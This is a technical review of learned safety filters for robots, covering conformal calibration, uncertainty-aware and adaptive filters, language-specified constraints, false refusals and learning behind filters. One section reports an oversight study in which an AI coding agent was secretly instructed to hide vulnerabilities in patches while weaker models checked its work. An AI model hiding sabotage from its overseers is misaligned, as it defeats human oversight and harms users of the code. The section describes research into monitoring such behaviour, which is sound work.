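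Conformal calibration sets the limit on u. For each held-out recording, the engineer finds the level of u that 95 per cent of its steps stay below, then ranks the recordings by this level. With 100 recordings and an error rate of 5 per cent, the limit is the 96th smallest level. A new recording of the same kind has at least a 95 per cent chance that no more than 5 per cent of its steps exceed the limit.

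This guarantee limits false alarms, whereas the conformal methods described earlier limit missed hazards. The held-out recordings contain only familiar steps, so they can show how often UNISafe would flag a familiar step but not how often it would miss an unfamiliar one.

UNISafe then treats any step beyond the limit as a failure by replacing ℓ(z) in the recursion with

min{ℓ(z), κ(limit − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. As a result, V is also negative in states from which the robot can't avoid unfamiliar steps, and the backup policy learns to steer back towards familiar ones. If even the backup policy's action exceeds the limit, Seo and colleagues recommend that the robot halt and ask for help.

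### What UNISafe prevented and what it cost

In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data were 1,000 safe drives and 50 random ones. LatentSafe classified 30 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting states, in which the car pointed towards the obstacle, LatentSafe's backup policy kept the car safe 63 per cent of the time and UNISafe's 82 per cent. Over all of the roughly 10,000 starting states, the figures were 98 per cent for LatentSafe and 97 per cent for UNISafe. With 500 or more random drives in the training data, the two classified states equally accurately, so the allowance for uncertainty helped only when data were scarce.

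In a harder simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter had 1,000 trials:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe, randomness not separated out | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

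The last version uses a simpler measure of disagreement that does not separate randomness from a lack of data. It had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but it left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also applied the filters to a task policy trained by imitation. LatentSafe increased the policy's failure rate from 44 to 51 per cent, so a filter that relies on a wrong model can do harm. UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 15 per cent but left 28 per cent of the trials unfinished.

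In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The team collected 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. They replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed. With LatentSafe, 82 per cent of the replays failed again, compared with 8 per cent with UNISafe. Because the team replayed only failed attempts, these figures don't measure how often the filters would have blocked a safe move. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm with UNISafe active could still tilt and pull the blocks carefully.

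### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) object in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that UNISafe can be too cautious, because it keeps a machine out of unfamiliar places even when they are harmless. For example, in UNISafe's own car test, the recordings covered only a square around the obstacle, so driving out of the square was safe but unfamiliar. To stop UNISafe from penalising this, Seo and colleagues tracked the car's true position and switched the penalty off outside the square, which a filter that has only camera images could not do.

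Seo and colleagues acknowledge that familiar steps can also be unsafe, because the predictors can agree and still be wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that long imagined runs tend to drift towards latent states that are well represented in the model's training data. The predictors then disagree less even as their predictions become less accurate. As Mootz and colleagues point out, an encoder can also map a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent state. Comparing the predictors would not reveal this.

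### A threshold that moves with observed errors

Huriot and colleagues leave the learned value alone and adjust the filter's caution while the machine runs. Their method, ACoFi (Adaptive Conformal Filtering), starts from Q(z, a), the predicted safety value of taking action a in state z. After the step, the next image gives a new estimate,

R = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), V(z_next)}.

The score for the step is max(Q − R, 0), so only overestimates of safety count. ACoFi stores the scores and uses their (1 − α_t) quantile, q_t, as its allowance for error. If a new score exceeds q_t, then err_t = 1, and otherwise err_t = 0. The update rule is

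α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate and λ is the learning rate. The task policy's next action passes if its predicted value exceeds

q_{t+1} + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ(z_{t+1}).

In the car test below, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each error lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. If α_t starts at 0.2, five errors in a row bring it to 0. The allowance then becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over.

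With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, the threshold is about 0.12 when the allowance is 0, so an action with a predicted value of 0.5 passes. If the allowance grows to 0.6, the threshold rises to about 0.72 and the filter rejects the same action.

The long-run error rate approaches α even when conditions change, because the bound does not require exchangeable steps. With these settings, the average error rate after T steps differs from 0.2 by at most 17/T, which is less than 0.03 after 600 steps.

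The bound applies to the learned safety value, not to true violations. An error occurs when the filter's prediction exceeds the next estimate by more than the filter's allowance, and both the prediction and the estimate come from learned networks. If ℓ and V were 5 for every state, the filter would never record an error and would allow every action, including those that cause collisions.

The bound also averages over all steps, so it does not support Huriot and colleagues' conclusion that, when α is 0.2, at least 80 per cent of the steps on which the task policy acts will meet the safety condition. If the backup policy acts on 42 per cent of the steps, all the errors could fall on the other 58 per cent, giving an error rate of about 34 per cent on those steps.

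In the first test, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The test compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. Under the training conditions, the learned value fell too low on 1.2 steps per run with the fixed threshold and never with ACoFi. When random disturbances affected both speed and steering, it fell too low on 3.4 steps per run with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi.

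The second test was a harder driving task with runs of 1,000 steps. The learned value was too low on 140 steps per run with the fixed threshold and on 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2. These step counts also rely on the learned value, and Huriot and colleagues do not report how often the car hit an obstacle. The car reached only about 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one.

### The worst value over plausible model errors

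*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) presents a test in which both UNISafe and ACoFi fail. A simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictions in UNISafe still agree because all its predictors learned the old speed. ACoFi's score stays at zero for several steps because the learned value and the estimate used to check it depend on the same wrong model. The car hits the obstacle with either filter.

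Their own filter measures the world model's error directly. At each step, it calculates the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. It uses ACoFi's update rule to turn past distances into a radius, then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety value:

V̄(z′) = min of V(z) over all z within the radius of z′.

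Suppose the predicted next state has a value of 0.5, but a state within the radius has a value of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.15, the filter calls the backup policy. If the model had recently been accurate, the radius might be too small to include that state, and the filter would allow the action. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rises sharply and the filter steers the car away in time.

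At the start of each run, when the filter has little evidence about the model's accuracy, it uses a maximum radius set from held-out recordings. A larger maximum would protect against larger errors but might include latent states that can't occur in reality.

The guarantee limits how often the model's error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm described below, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the error does so on no more than 30 per cent of steps, plus 17/T. With the settings for the real arm, the chance is only 75 per cent and the limit is 45 per cent of steps, plus 17/T. The guarantee does not cover safety violations, and it assumes that new runs resemble the held-out ones. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's interventions can break this assumption if the held-out recordings contain no similar recoveries.

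In simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures. With delayed camera images or a changed model time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often kept the arm stuck in unfamiliar states. The new filter completed the task most often under these changes and failed much less often than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

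Cao and Bansal tested each filter on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying 20 failed and 20 successful attempts under each of three conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the images were ten steps old, or about two-thirds of a second, the best older filter prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but still fast enough for the arm's 15 steps per second.

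The method can react only after the model has made an error, so if the first bad prediction comes just before an accident, the starting radius is the only protection.

### Constraints given as images or sentences

All of these filters learn one fixed failure set, but a user may want to change the constraint. For example, a robot that sweeps a table may have to keep objects out of a corner one day and collect them there the next. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of what the robot must avoid. During training, it treats randomly chosen images from the recordings as forbidden, so the filter learns to avoid what is shown in whichever image it receives.

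AnySafe measures how similar the current latent state is to the forbidden one and uses conformal calibration to set the threshold at which they count as too similar. The guarantee covers only this comparison. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned safety value and assume that the value's errors are small.

It is often easier to specify a constraint with a sentence than with images. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built an early language-based filter for robots that drive around a building. When a person says "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", a vision-language model draws a box around that area in the camera image. The robot uses depth measurements to project the box onto its floor map, adds it to the failure set and recomputes the safe set. The filter uses a known model of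 the robot's motion, so only the constraint comes from the images.

The size of the forbidden area depended on how the instruction was worded. In a simulated home gym, "floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the size of the true one, so the filter missed at least 17 per cent of the true area. "Exercise station" produced an area 4.04 times too large, covering most of the room. Recomputing the safe set took about 3 seconds, long enough for a robot at the simulation's top speed of 1 metre per second to travel about 3 metres. When the instruction came too late, the robot entered the forbidden area, and the filter could only steer it out as quickly as possible.

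*From Words to Safety* (2025) translates instructions into predefined constraint templates and locates the objects mentioned in the instructions in three dimensions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead trains one safety value function that takes both the instruction and the camera images as input. A pretrained robot model turns the two into a single latent state, so the same scene can be safe under "avoid the milk box" and unsafe under "avoid the wine bottle".

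They compared this language filter with a set of separate filters, one for each constraint, over 50 simulated scenes per task:

| Task and result | No filter | Separate filters | Language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
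| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: task completed | 0% | 34% | 52% |

The language filter did best on stacking, where the instructions differed only in the colour of the block to grasp next. It was unreliable at avoiding collisions. Poor vision was not the only cause, because a version given the exact positions of all objects still collided in 46 per cent of the block-moving scenes.

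Tabbara and colleagues used exact distances in the simulator to label failures for training. They had hoped to use vision-language models instead, which would allow constraints such as "do not spill". They tested eleven of these models on 250 images of failures and 250 safe images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labelled 95.2 per cent of the safe images but only 56.4 per cent of the failures. Two others labelled every image safe. A filter trained on such labels would miss many hazards.

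### Constraints the filter has not seen in training

A language filter would be most useful if it could follow instructions about objects absent from its training. To test this, Tabbara and colleagues set up scenes with two objects and named one as forbidden. They then steered the robot towards each object in turn. A good filter should block the approach to the forbidden object and allow contact with the other.

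With familiar objects in the block-moving task, the robot hit the named object in 26 per cent of trials and touched the other in 74 per cent. With new objects, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so the filter treated the named and unnamed objects almost alike. If this test also used 50 scenes, the gap of 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. On the wiping task, the gap narrowed only from 18 to 14 points, but collisions with the named object rose from 38 to 56 per cent.

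New colours caused less trouble in the stacking task. With three blocks, the robot followed the correct order in 82 per cent of trials, about the same as with familiar colours. With four blocks, the figure dropped from 64 to 44 per cent. When both colours and shapes were new, it followed the correct order for three blocks in 72 per cent of trials.

These objects and colours were new to the filter but probably not to the pretrained model that supplies its latent states, which may explain why some of the skill transferred. Every new instruction was also one of the two types used in training, to avoid an object or to grasp the right one. Tabbara and colleagues leave generalisation to other types of constraint for future work.

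## Counting the safe actions a filter refuses

A camera-based filter can meet its target for missed hazards and still keep a robot from finishing its task, because conformal calibration does not limit false refusals. In their November 2026 study of latent safety filters, Mootz and colleagues measured how many false refusals come from the latent state. If an encoder gives a safe scene and an unsafe scene the same latent state, a filter that reads only this state and the proposed action has to treat both scenes alike, so it either misses the hazard or refuses the safe action.

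### Cells and the overlap

The measurement uses logged transitions, each with a latent state, an action and a label for whether the action turned out to be a hazard. Latent states are continuous, so two transitions almost never match exactly, and Mootz and colleagues group transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

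They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and misses no logged hazard must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions. Suppose cell j contains a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards. To miss no hazard, the filter has to refuse every cell where b_j is at least 1, including all the safe transitions there. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

(sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells),

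which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches the minimum.

For example, take 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 19 |

The filter has to refuse cells B and C, so the overlap is 40 per cent. If the engineer tolerates one missed hazard in 20, the filter can accept cell B, which allows 30 more safe actions and lowers false refusals to 10 per cent.

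The theorem does not apply to a trained classifier, which can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell and so may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap includes. The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It is 100 per cent if one cell contains everything and zero if every transition has its own cell. With fixed cells, more data tends to raise the overlap, because a single hazard is enough to count every safe action in its cell. Two encoders are therefore comparable only if they have the same number of cells and use the same data.

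### Three encoders in one maze

Mootz and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The encoders receive two small camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. Each action consists of five short pushes, and the backup policy brakes the ball. An action counts as a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

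The planner always used the same world model, while the filter used one of three encoders:

- The planner's own encoder learned to predict the next latent state, without safety labels.
- A jointly trained encoder learned the same task and also learned to predict the safety labels.
- A separate safety encoder learned only to predict hazards and braking times. It compresses each scene to 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the other two.

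The researchers trained the same small classifier on each latent state and calibrated it to miss 2 per cent of hazards. They had 598 calibration hazards, one per episode, so k = ⌊0.02 × 599⌋ = 11 and the threshold was the 11th smallest score.

| Encoder | Overlap | Hazards missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 1.8% | 30% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 2.1% | 32% |
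| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 16% |

The two miss rates above 2 per cent are within sampling error. The high overlaps are partly due to the size of the cells. The 96,000 transitions were divided into 900 cells, and about one transition in six was a hazard, so few cells could be free of hazards unless the encoder separated hazards from safe transitions well. With twice as many groups of latent states, the overlap fell to 84–86 per cent for the planner's encoder and 37 per cent for the safety encoder.

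The researchers then ran the planner behind each filter. The first two columns give percentages of the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and the last two give percentages of all 150 episodes:

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state, including the block | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
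| Planner's own encoder | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained encoder | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

Refusing 30 per cent of safe actions left the ball stuck in 61 per cent of episodes. This is plausible because refusals tend to repeat. After braking, the ball is in nearly the same place, the planner is likely to propose a similar action, and the filter refuses again.

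The safety encoder's filter reached as many goals as the planner did without a filter. It allowed contacts in 7 per cent of episodes in total, compared with 4 and 1 per cent for the other two encoders' filters. A stationary ball can't hit anything, so filters with the same miss rate per hazard can have different contact rates per episode. The counts are also small, since 6 per cent of 150 episodes is nine. For this test, the safety encoder's filter used a different classifier, which refused 19 per cent of safe logged actions instead of 16.

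### A blind spot behind a good average

To check whether each encoder kept information about the block, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes. In each pair, the ball and the proposed action were the same, but the block was in a different place, so the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The safety encoder's filter decided correctly on both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs, compared with 10 per cent for the jointly trained encoder's filter.

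With the planner's encoder, the filter never distinguished between the two scenes in a pair. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs, causing 484 false refusals, and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, causing 116 missed hazards.

This filter still met the 2 per cent target, missing 1.8 per cent of all hazards in the logged test data. But it missed 15 per cent of the hazards that existed only because of the block. If 100 of 1,000 hazards involve the block, a filter that misses 15 of these and 3 of the other 900 misses 1.8 per cent overall. If half of the hazards involved the block, the same filter would miss about 8 per cent.

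*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example of the same problem. A doctor's predictions can be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients.

One remedy is to calibrate to a much stricter overall target. To miss at most 2 per cent of the hazards in any group that makes up at least a tenth of them, an engineer can set the overall target to 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 per cent. Even if every miss fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most 2 per cent. In the maze, this target raised false refusals from 30 to 67 per cent with the planner's encoder and from 16 to 28 per cent with the safety encoder. For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can protect every group of a given size with much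 narrower intervals than this approach gives, without further assumptions about the data.

An engineer who can name the groups in advance can calibrate for each one separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes such methods for large groups. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) groups states by their distance from the safety boundary and allows fewer errors close to it.

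In the maze, calibrating on block hazards alone would require at least 49 of them to meet a 2 per cent target. The planner's encoder would still provide no information about the block's location, so its filter would have to refuse many more safe actions. The engineer would also have to suspect the blind spot already.

Monitoring the world model's prediction errors may not reveal that the system is becoming unsafe. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system with one quantity that the encoder keeps and one that it drops. The latent model predicts the kept quantity perfectly, so its error is always zero. The system stays safe in a run where the dropped quantity starts at zero, but becomes increasingly unsafe in a run where that quantity starts slightly above zero and grows. The latent states and actions are identical in both runs, so a monitor that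 relies only on them cannot distinguish the two.

If the dropped quantity shrinks on its own, a fixed safety margin can be enough. This margin covers the largest drop in safety between states that share a latent state, plus an allowance for errors in the latent model. Calculating the margin requires the true states, while calculating the overlap requires only labelled transitions.

### Which refusals more data can remove

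False refusals can come from the chosen threshold, from a classifier with too little data, or from information missing from the representation. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated their filters to other miss rates and tested the same classifier on two simpler inputs. The table gives the share of safe actions each filter refused:

| Filter's input | 2% misses tolerated | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
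| Ball's position and velocity only | 56% | 37% | 8% |
| Exact state, including the block | 26% | 16% | 5% |
| Planner's own encoder | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 11% | 4% |

The threshold has a large effect on the results. At a tolerance of 20 per cent, the encoders hardly differ. Across 200 random draws of the calibration hazards, the false refusal rate with the planner's encoder was mostly between 26 and 34 per cent. More calibration hazards would make the threshold depend less on the draw, but more data can't remove refusals that follow from the tolerance itself.

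The filter with the exact state still refused 26 per cent of safe actions, which shows how much an imperfect classifier can contribute to unnecessary refusals. The simulator is deterministic, so the exact state and the action fully determine whether the action is a hazard, and missing information can't explain these refusals. A better classifier or more training data could reduce them. Better labels might also help, since the researchers had trained all the classifiers on an earlier set of labels that ignored contacts during the pushes.

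The planner's encoder and the input with only position and velocity both lack the block, yet their false refusal rates differ by 26 percentage points. The choice of encoder evidently also affects how easily a small classifier can learn about the walls, so the 30 per cent figure for the planner's encoder does not isolate the effect of the missing block.

Training a new encoder can restore the block because it is in the images, but passing more transitions through the same encoder cannot. A new encoder doesn't help when the sensors don't record the relevant fact. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tests this case with a robot arm that tips an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. The researchers calibrated two filters, one using a camera and the other using a camera and a touch sensor, to each miss about 12 per cent of spills.

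In 50 trials with a full bottle, each filter allowed 14 per cent of the pours. In 50 trials with an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera filter allowed 18 per cent and the filter with touch allowed 60 per cent. More camera images of closed bottles would not have eliminated this difference.

Whether a bottle is full appears random from camera data alone, but the filter can learn to predict it when a touch sensor is added. According to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), adding features can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that extra features can also increase epistemic uncertainty, so the filter may need many more examples before a new sensor reduces false refusals.

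Even where more data would help, the filter may prevent the machine from collecting it, as with the corridor robot that never visited 6.5 metres. Mootz and colleagues avoided this problem because their data came from random actions in a simulator with no filter.

### From random actions to a planner's proposals

Those random actions also limit the guarantee, because the planner's hazards may differ from the ones used for calibration. In the logged data, each action consisted of five separate random pushes, which partly cancel out. The planner held one push for all five steps, which can make the ball move much faster. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's proposals for future work. Their results come from one maze and one world model, and they trained the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder only once each.

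Recalibrating on the planner's proposals would not fully solve the problem, because the new threshold changes which actions the machine executes and therefore which situations it meets next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this circularity for a robot near pedestrians, who react to its movements. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) bounds how much the scores can shift from one policy to the next and adjusts the guarantee to allow for that shift. A larger allowance makes a filter more cautious, so it may refuse more safe actions.

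### Caution and task success in AI oversight

Research on AI oversight faces the same trade-off when weaker models check the actions of a stronger one. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers score each proposed action and a cautious baseline action. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ,

where U is the agent's own score for the action, Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and for the baseline, and λ sets the level of caution. As in the method of Huriot and colleagues, caution increases after each violation and decreases otherwise, which keeps the long-run violation rate close to a target.

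When overseers can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, the system refuses both. Suppose the agent scores a harmful action 5 points above the baseline. If the action's Δ is 2, a λ of 2.5 is enough to block it, but if its Δ is only 0.5, λ has to be at least 10. A harmless action that scores 2 points above the baseline and has a Δ of 0.3 passes when λ is 2.5, because 2 − (2.5 × 0.3) = 1.25, which is positive. The same action is blocked when λ is 10, because 2 − (10 × 0.3) = −1.

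In one test, a language model played a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tracks ethical violations such as deception and theft. Five smaller models acted as overseers. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
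| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15 per cent target, violations fell by about 40 per cent with no visible loss of reward. Stricter targets reduced the reward, although rewards varied by 7 to 13 points between runs. A language model judged which actions were violations.

Caution reduced performance more in a software test with 300 real programming issues. An AI agent wrote three patches for each issue, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten overseers checked each patch with only four random files from the project for context. Always choosing the least thorough patch solved 12 per cent of the issues, while always choosing the most thorough one solved 29 per cent but let through a vulnerability in 55 per cent of cases. With a 5 per cent target, the system solved 14.3 per cent of the issues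 and let through a vulnerability in 5 per cent of cases.

A perfect overseer would have accepted the most thorough patch in the 45 per cent of cases where it was clean and used the least thorough patch in the rest. If clean and tampered patches solve issues equally often, this would have solved about 20 per cent of the issues (0.45 × 29 + 0.55 × 12) without any vulnerabilities. At the 5 per cent target, the overseers' errors therefore eliminated most of the possible gain over the least thorough patches. Overman and Bayati also caution that methods that control a long-run average are poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

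## What a policy trained behind a filter converges to

The planner in the maze test by Mootz and colleagues did not learn from the filter's rejections, and the ball often got stuck. A task policy that trains with the filter in place can learn which proposals the filter allows and look for another route, but researchers disagree about how well it can eventually perform.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal filter, one that intervenes only when an action would take the machine out of the maximal safe set, does not reduce performance in the long run. This contradicts the common view that hard safety constraints during training interfere with learning and limit the performance a policy can reach. The paper cites four papers from 2019 to 2023 for that view, along with studies in which a task policy that ignored its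 filter kept attempting unsafe actions, which made the machine chatter.

### The filtered decision process

Given a Markov decision process and a failure set, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those that avoid the failure set with probability 1. This is stricter than ProSh's limit on average cost, which allows some violations.

An action is safe in state s if every state it could lead to lies in the maximal safe set. A perfect filter φ turns each proposal a into an executed action φ(s, a) and has two properties:

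- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. The filtered decision process has the transition function and reward

T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, φ(s, a), s′) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

Suppose the edge in the corridor is known to be at 8 metres and the learner proposes going to 9. The filter sends the robot to 8 instead. The learner needs no information about the filter to record that proposing 9 led to 8 and earned the reward there.

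### The theorem and its proof

The theorem makes three claims:

1. The machine never leaves the maximal safe set during training, whatever the learner proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy in the original process.

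The first claim follows from the definition of a perfect filter. The second holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed rules.

The third compares two equations for the best achievable value. In the original problem, the learner may choose only safe actions:

V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′)].

In the filtered process it may propose anything, but the filter decides what happens:

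V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · expected V(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions. It never produces an unsafe one, and it produces every safe one because each safe proposal passes unchanged. The two maxima are therefore equal. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal too. A policy run through the filter also takes the same actions and earns the same rewards in both processes, which completes the proof.

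The theorem compares the trained policy with the best safe policy, not with the best policy overall. If an unsafe shortcut yields more reward, the filter reduces the achievable reward by the difference, as its designer intended.

Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that

- a perfect filter exists and does not change;
- the maximal safe set is not empty, and every episode starts inside it;
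- the transition probabilities and rewards are fixed, and the rewards are bounded;
- the learning algorithm's own conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold behind the filter.

Noise can break the second assumption. If gusts of any strength are possible, however unlikely, there may be no state from which a policy can guarantee it will never fail. The last assumption is also demanding, because the convergence proofs that Oh and colleagues rely on cover methods such as Q-learning with a table of values, but their experiments used neural networks.

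### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target among four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle. A square wall surrounds the area in each task, and hitting a pillar or crossing the wall is a violation.

The car has at least 40 sensor readings, far too many to calculate the maximal safe set exactly. The researchers therefore trained a backup policy and a safety value by reinforcement learning and built two filters from them. The value-based filter overrides a proposal when the learned value is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposal followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepts the proposal only if the car can nearly stop without a violation. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so this filter does not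 need the learned value to be correct.

The comparison methods were CPO, which limits the expected cost of violations, and an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. Over five random seeds, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either comparison method had. The filtered policies' final returns matched or exceeded those of the comparison methods. On Circle, the policy trained behind the rollout-based filter earned considerably more than the one behind the value-based filter or the unfiltered learner.

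These results show that a good approximate filter need not reduce performance on two fairly simple tasks. They do not test the theorem directly, because neither filter is perfect and the paper does not give the best safe return for either task. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training, which took 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, and exclude the backup policy's earlier 2 million steps of training in the simulator.

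### The cap set by an over-cautious filter

A filter that learns its constraint from limited data will usually refuse some safe actions. The proof above still works for any fixed filter if "actions the filter can output" replaces "safe actions". The highest return a learner can reach behind the filter is then the best return among the policies the filter permits.

Suppose the corridor's true edge is at 8 metres. A goal at 6.5 metres gives a reward of 1, a goal at 5 metres gives 0.6, and each episode ends at the first goal the robot chooses to collect. A perfect filter allows both, so a successful learner earns 1. The filter with δ = 0.05 estimates the risk at 6.5 metres as 0.1, so it stops the robot at 6 metres. No learner can then earn more than 0.6, regardless of algorithm or training time. More information about the constraint can raise this limit. For example, a demonstration that ruled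 out an edge at 6 metres would raise it to 1.

The cap depends on whether the best policy needs the safe actions that the filter blocks, not on what share of safe actions it blocks. A filter can block 30 per cent of safe actions without lowering long-run performance if the best policy needs none of the blocked ones. The corridor filter wouldn't lower long-run performance either if the better goal were at 5.9 metres.

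### When the filter misses a hazard

With δ = 0.2, the filter lets the robot go as far as 7 metres, so the learner earns 1. But if the edge is at 6 metres, a learner that isn't penalised for crossing it still goes to 6.5 metres. Given the data, the probability of this violation was 0.1 before training, but if the edge is at 6 metres, the trained policy crosses it in every episode.

A missed hazard therefore invalidates the theorem's first claim. Convergence can make matters worse, because the best policy behind the filter uses the missed action if it yields a high reward, much as the Road Runner agent learned to exploit the Blocker's mistakes.

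Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, provide examples of both kinds of error in a task simple enough for them to calculate the best safe return. A simulated object moves along a line, with an acceleration between −1 and 1. It has to stay between positions −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2. The best safe policy therefore moves close to a boundary and stops there. Returns are negative, so a value closer to zero is better:

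| Filter during training and use | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, for comparison | −219.4 | 100% |
| Exact barrier | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH's learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Simplified barrier, gain 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Simplified barrier, gain 3 | −187.5 | 0% |

The policy trained behind the exact barrier came within 0.03 of the best safe return, as expected from the theorem. The simplified barrier treats the object as if it could change speed instantly. If it limits speed to the gain times the distance to the boundary, then half a unit away, a gain of 0.5 allows a speed of 0.25 and a gain of 3 allows 1.5. At that distance the object can stop in time from speeds up to 1, so the first limit is too cautious and the second is too fast. A designer who looked only at returns would have chosen the filter with a gain of 3, which produced the highest return in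 the table but a violation in every run.

### How FAITH's filter works

FAITH trains three networks for safety. The first, a critic, estimates the worst harm that will follow an action even if the machine acts as safely as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)},

where h is positive during a violation and grows with its severity. The second, the backup actor, learns to pick the action with the lowest Q, which approximates the minimum in this formula, and runs only during training. The third network is the filter. It takes the state and the proposal a and returns an executed action b, and training minimises

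‖b − a‖² + λ · max(Q(s, b) + m, 0),

where m is a safety margin. The first term keeps changes small, and the second penalises predicted harm. With a large λ, safety comes first. If every available action would lead to a violation, the same formula favours the least harmful one.

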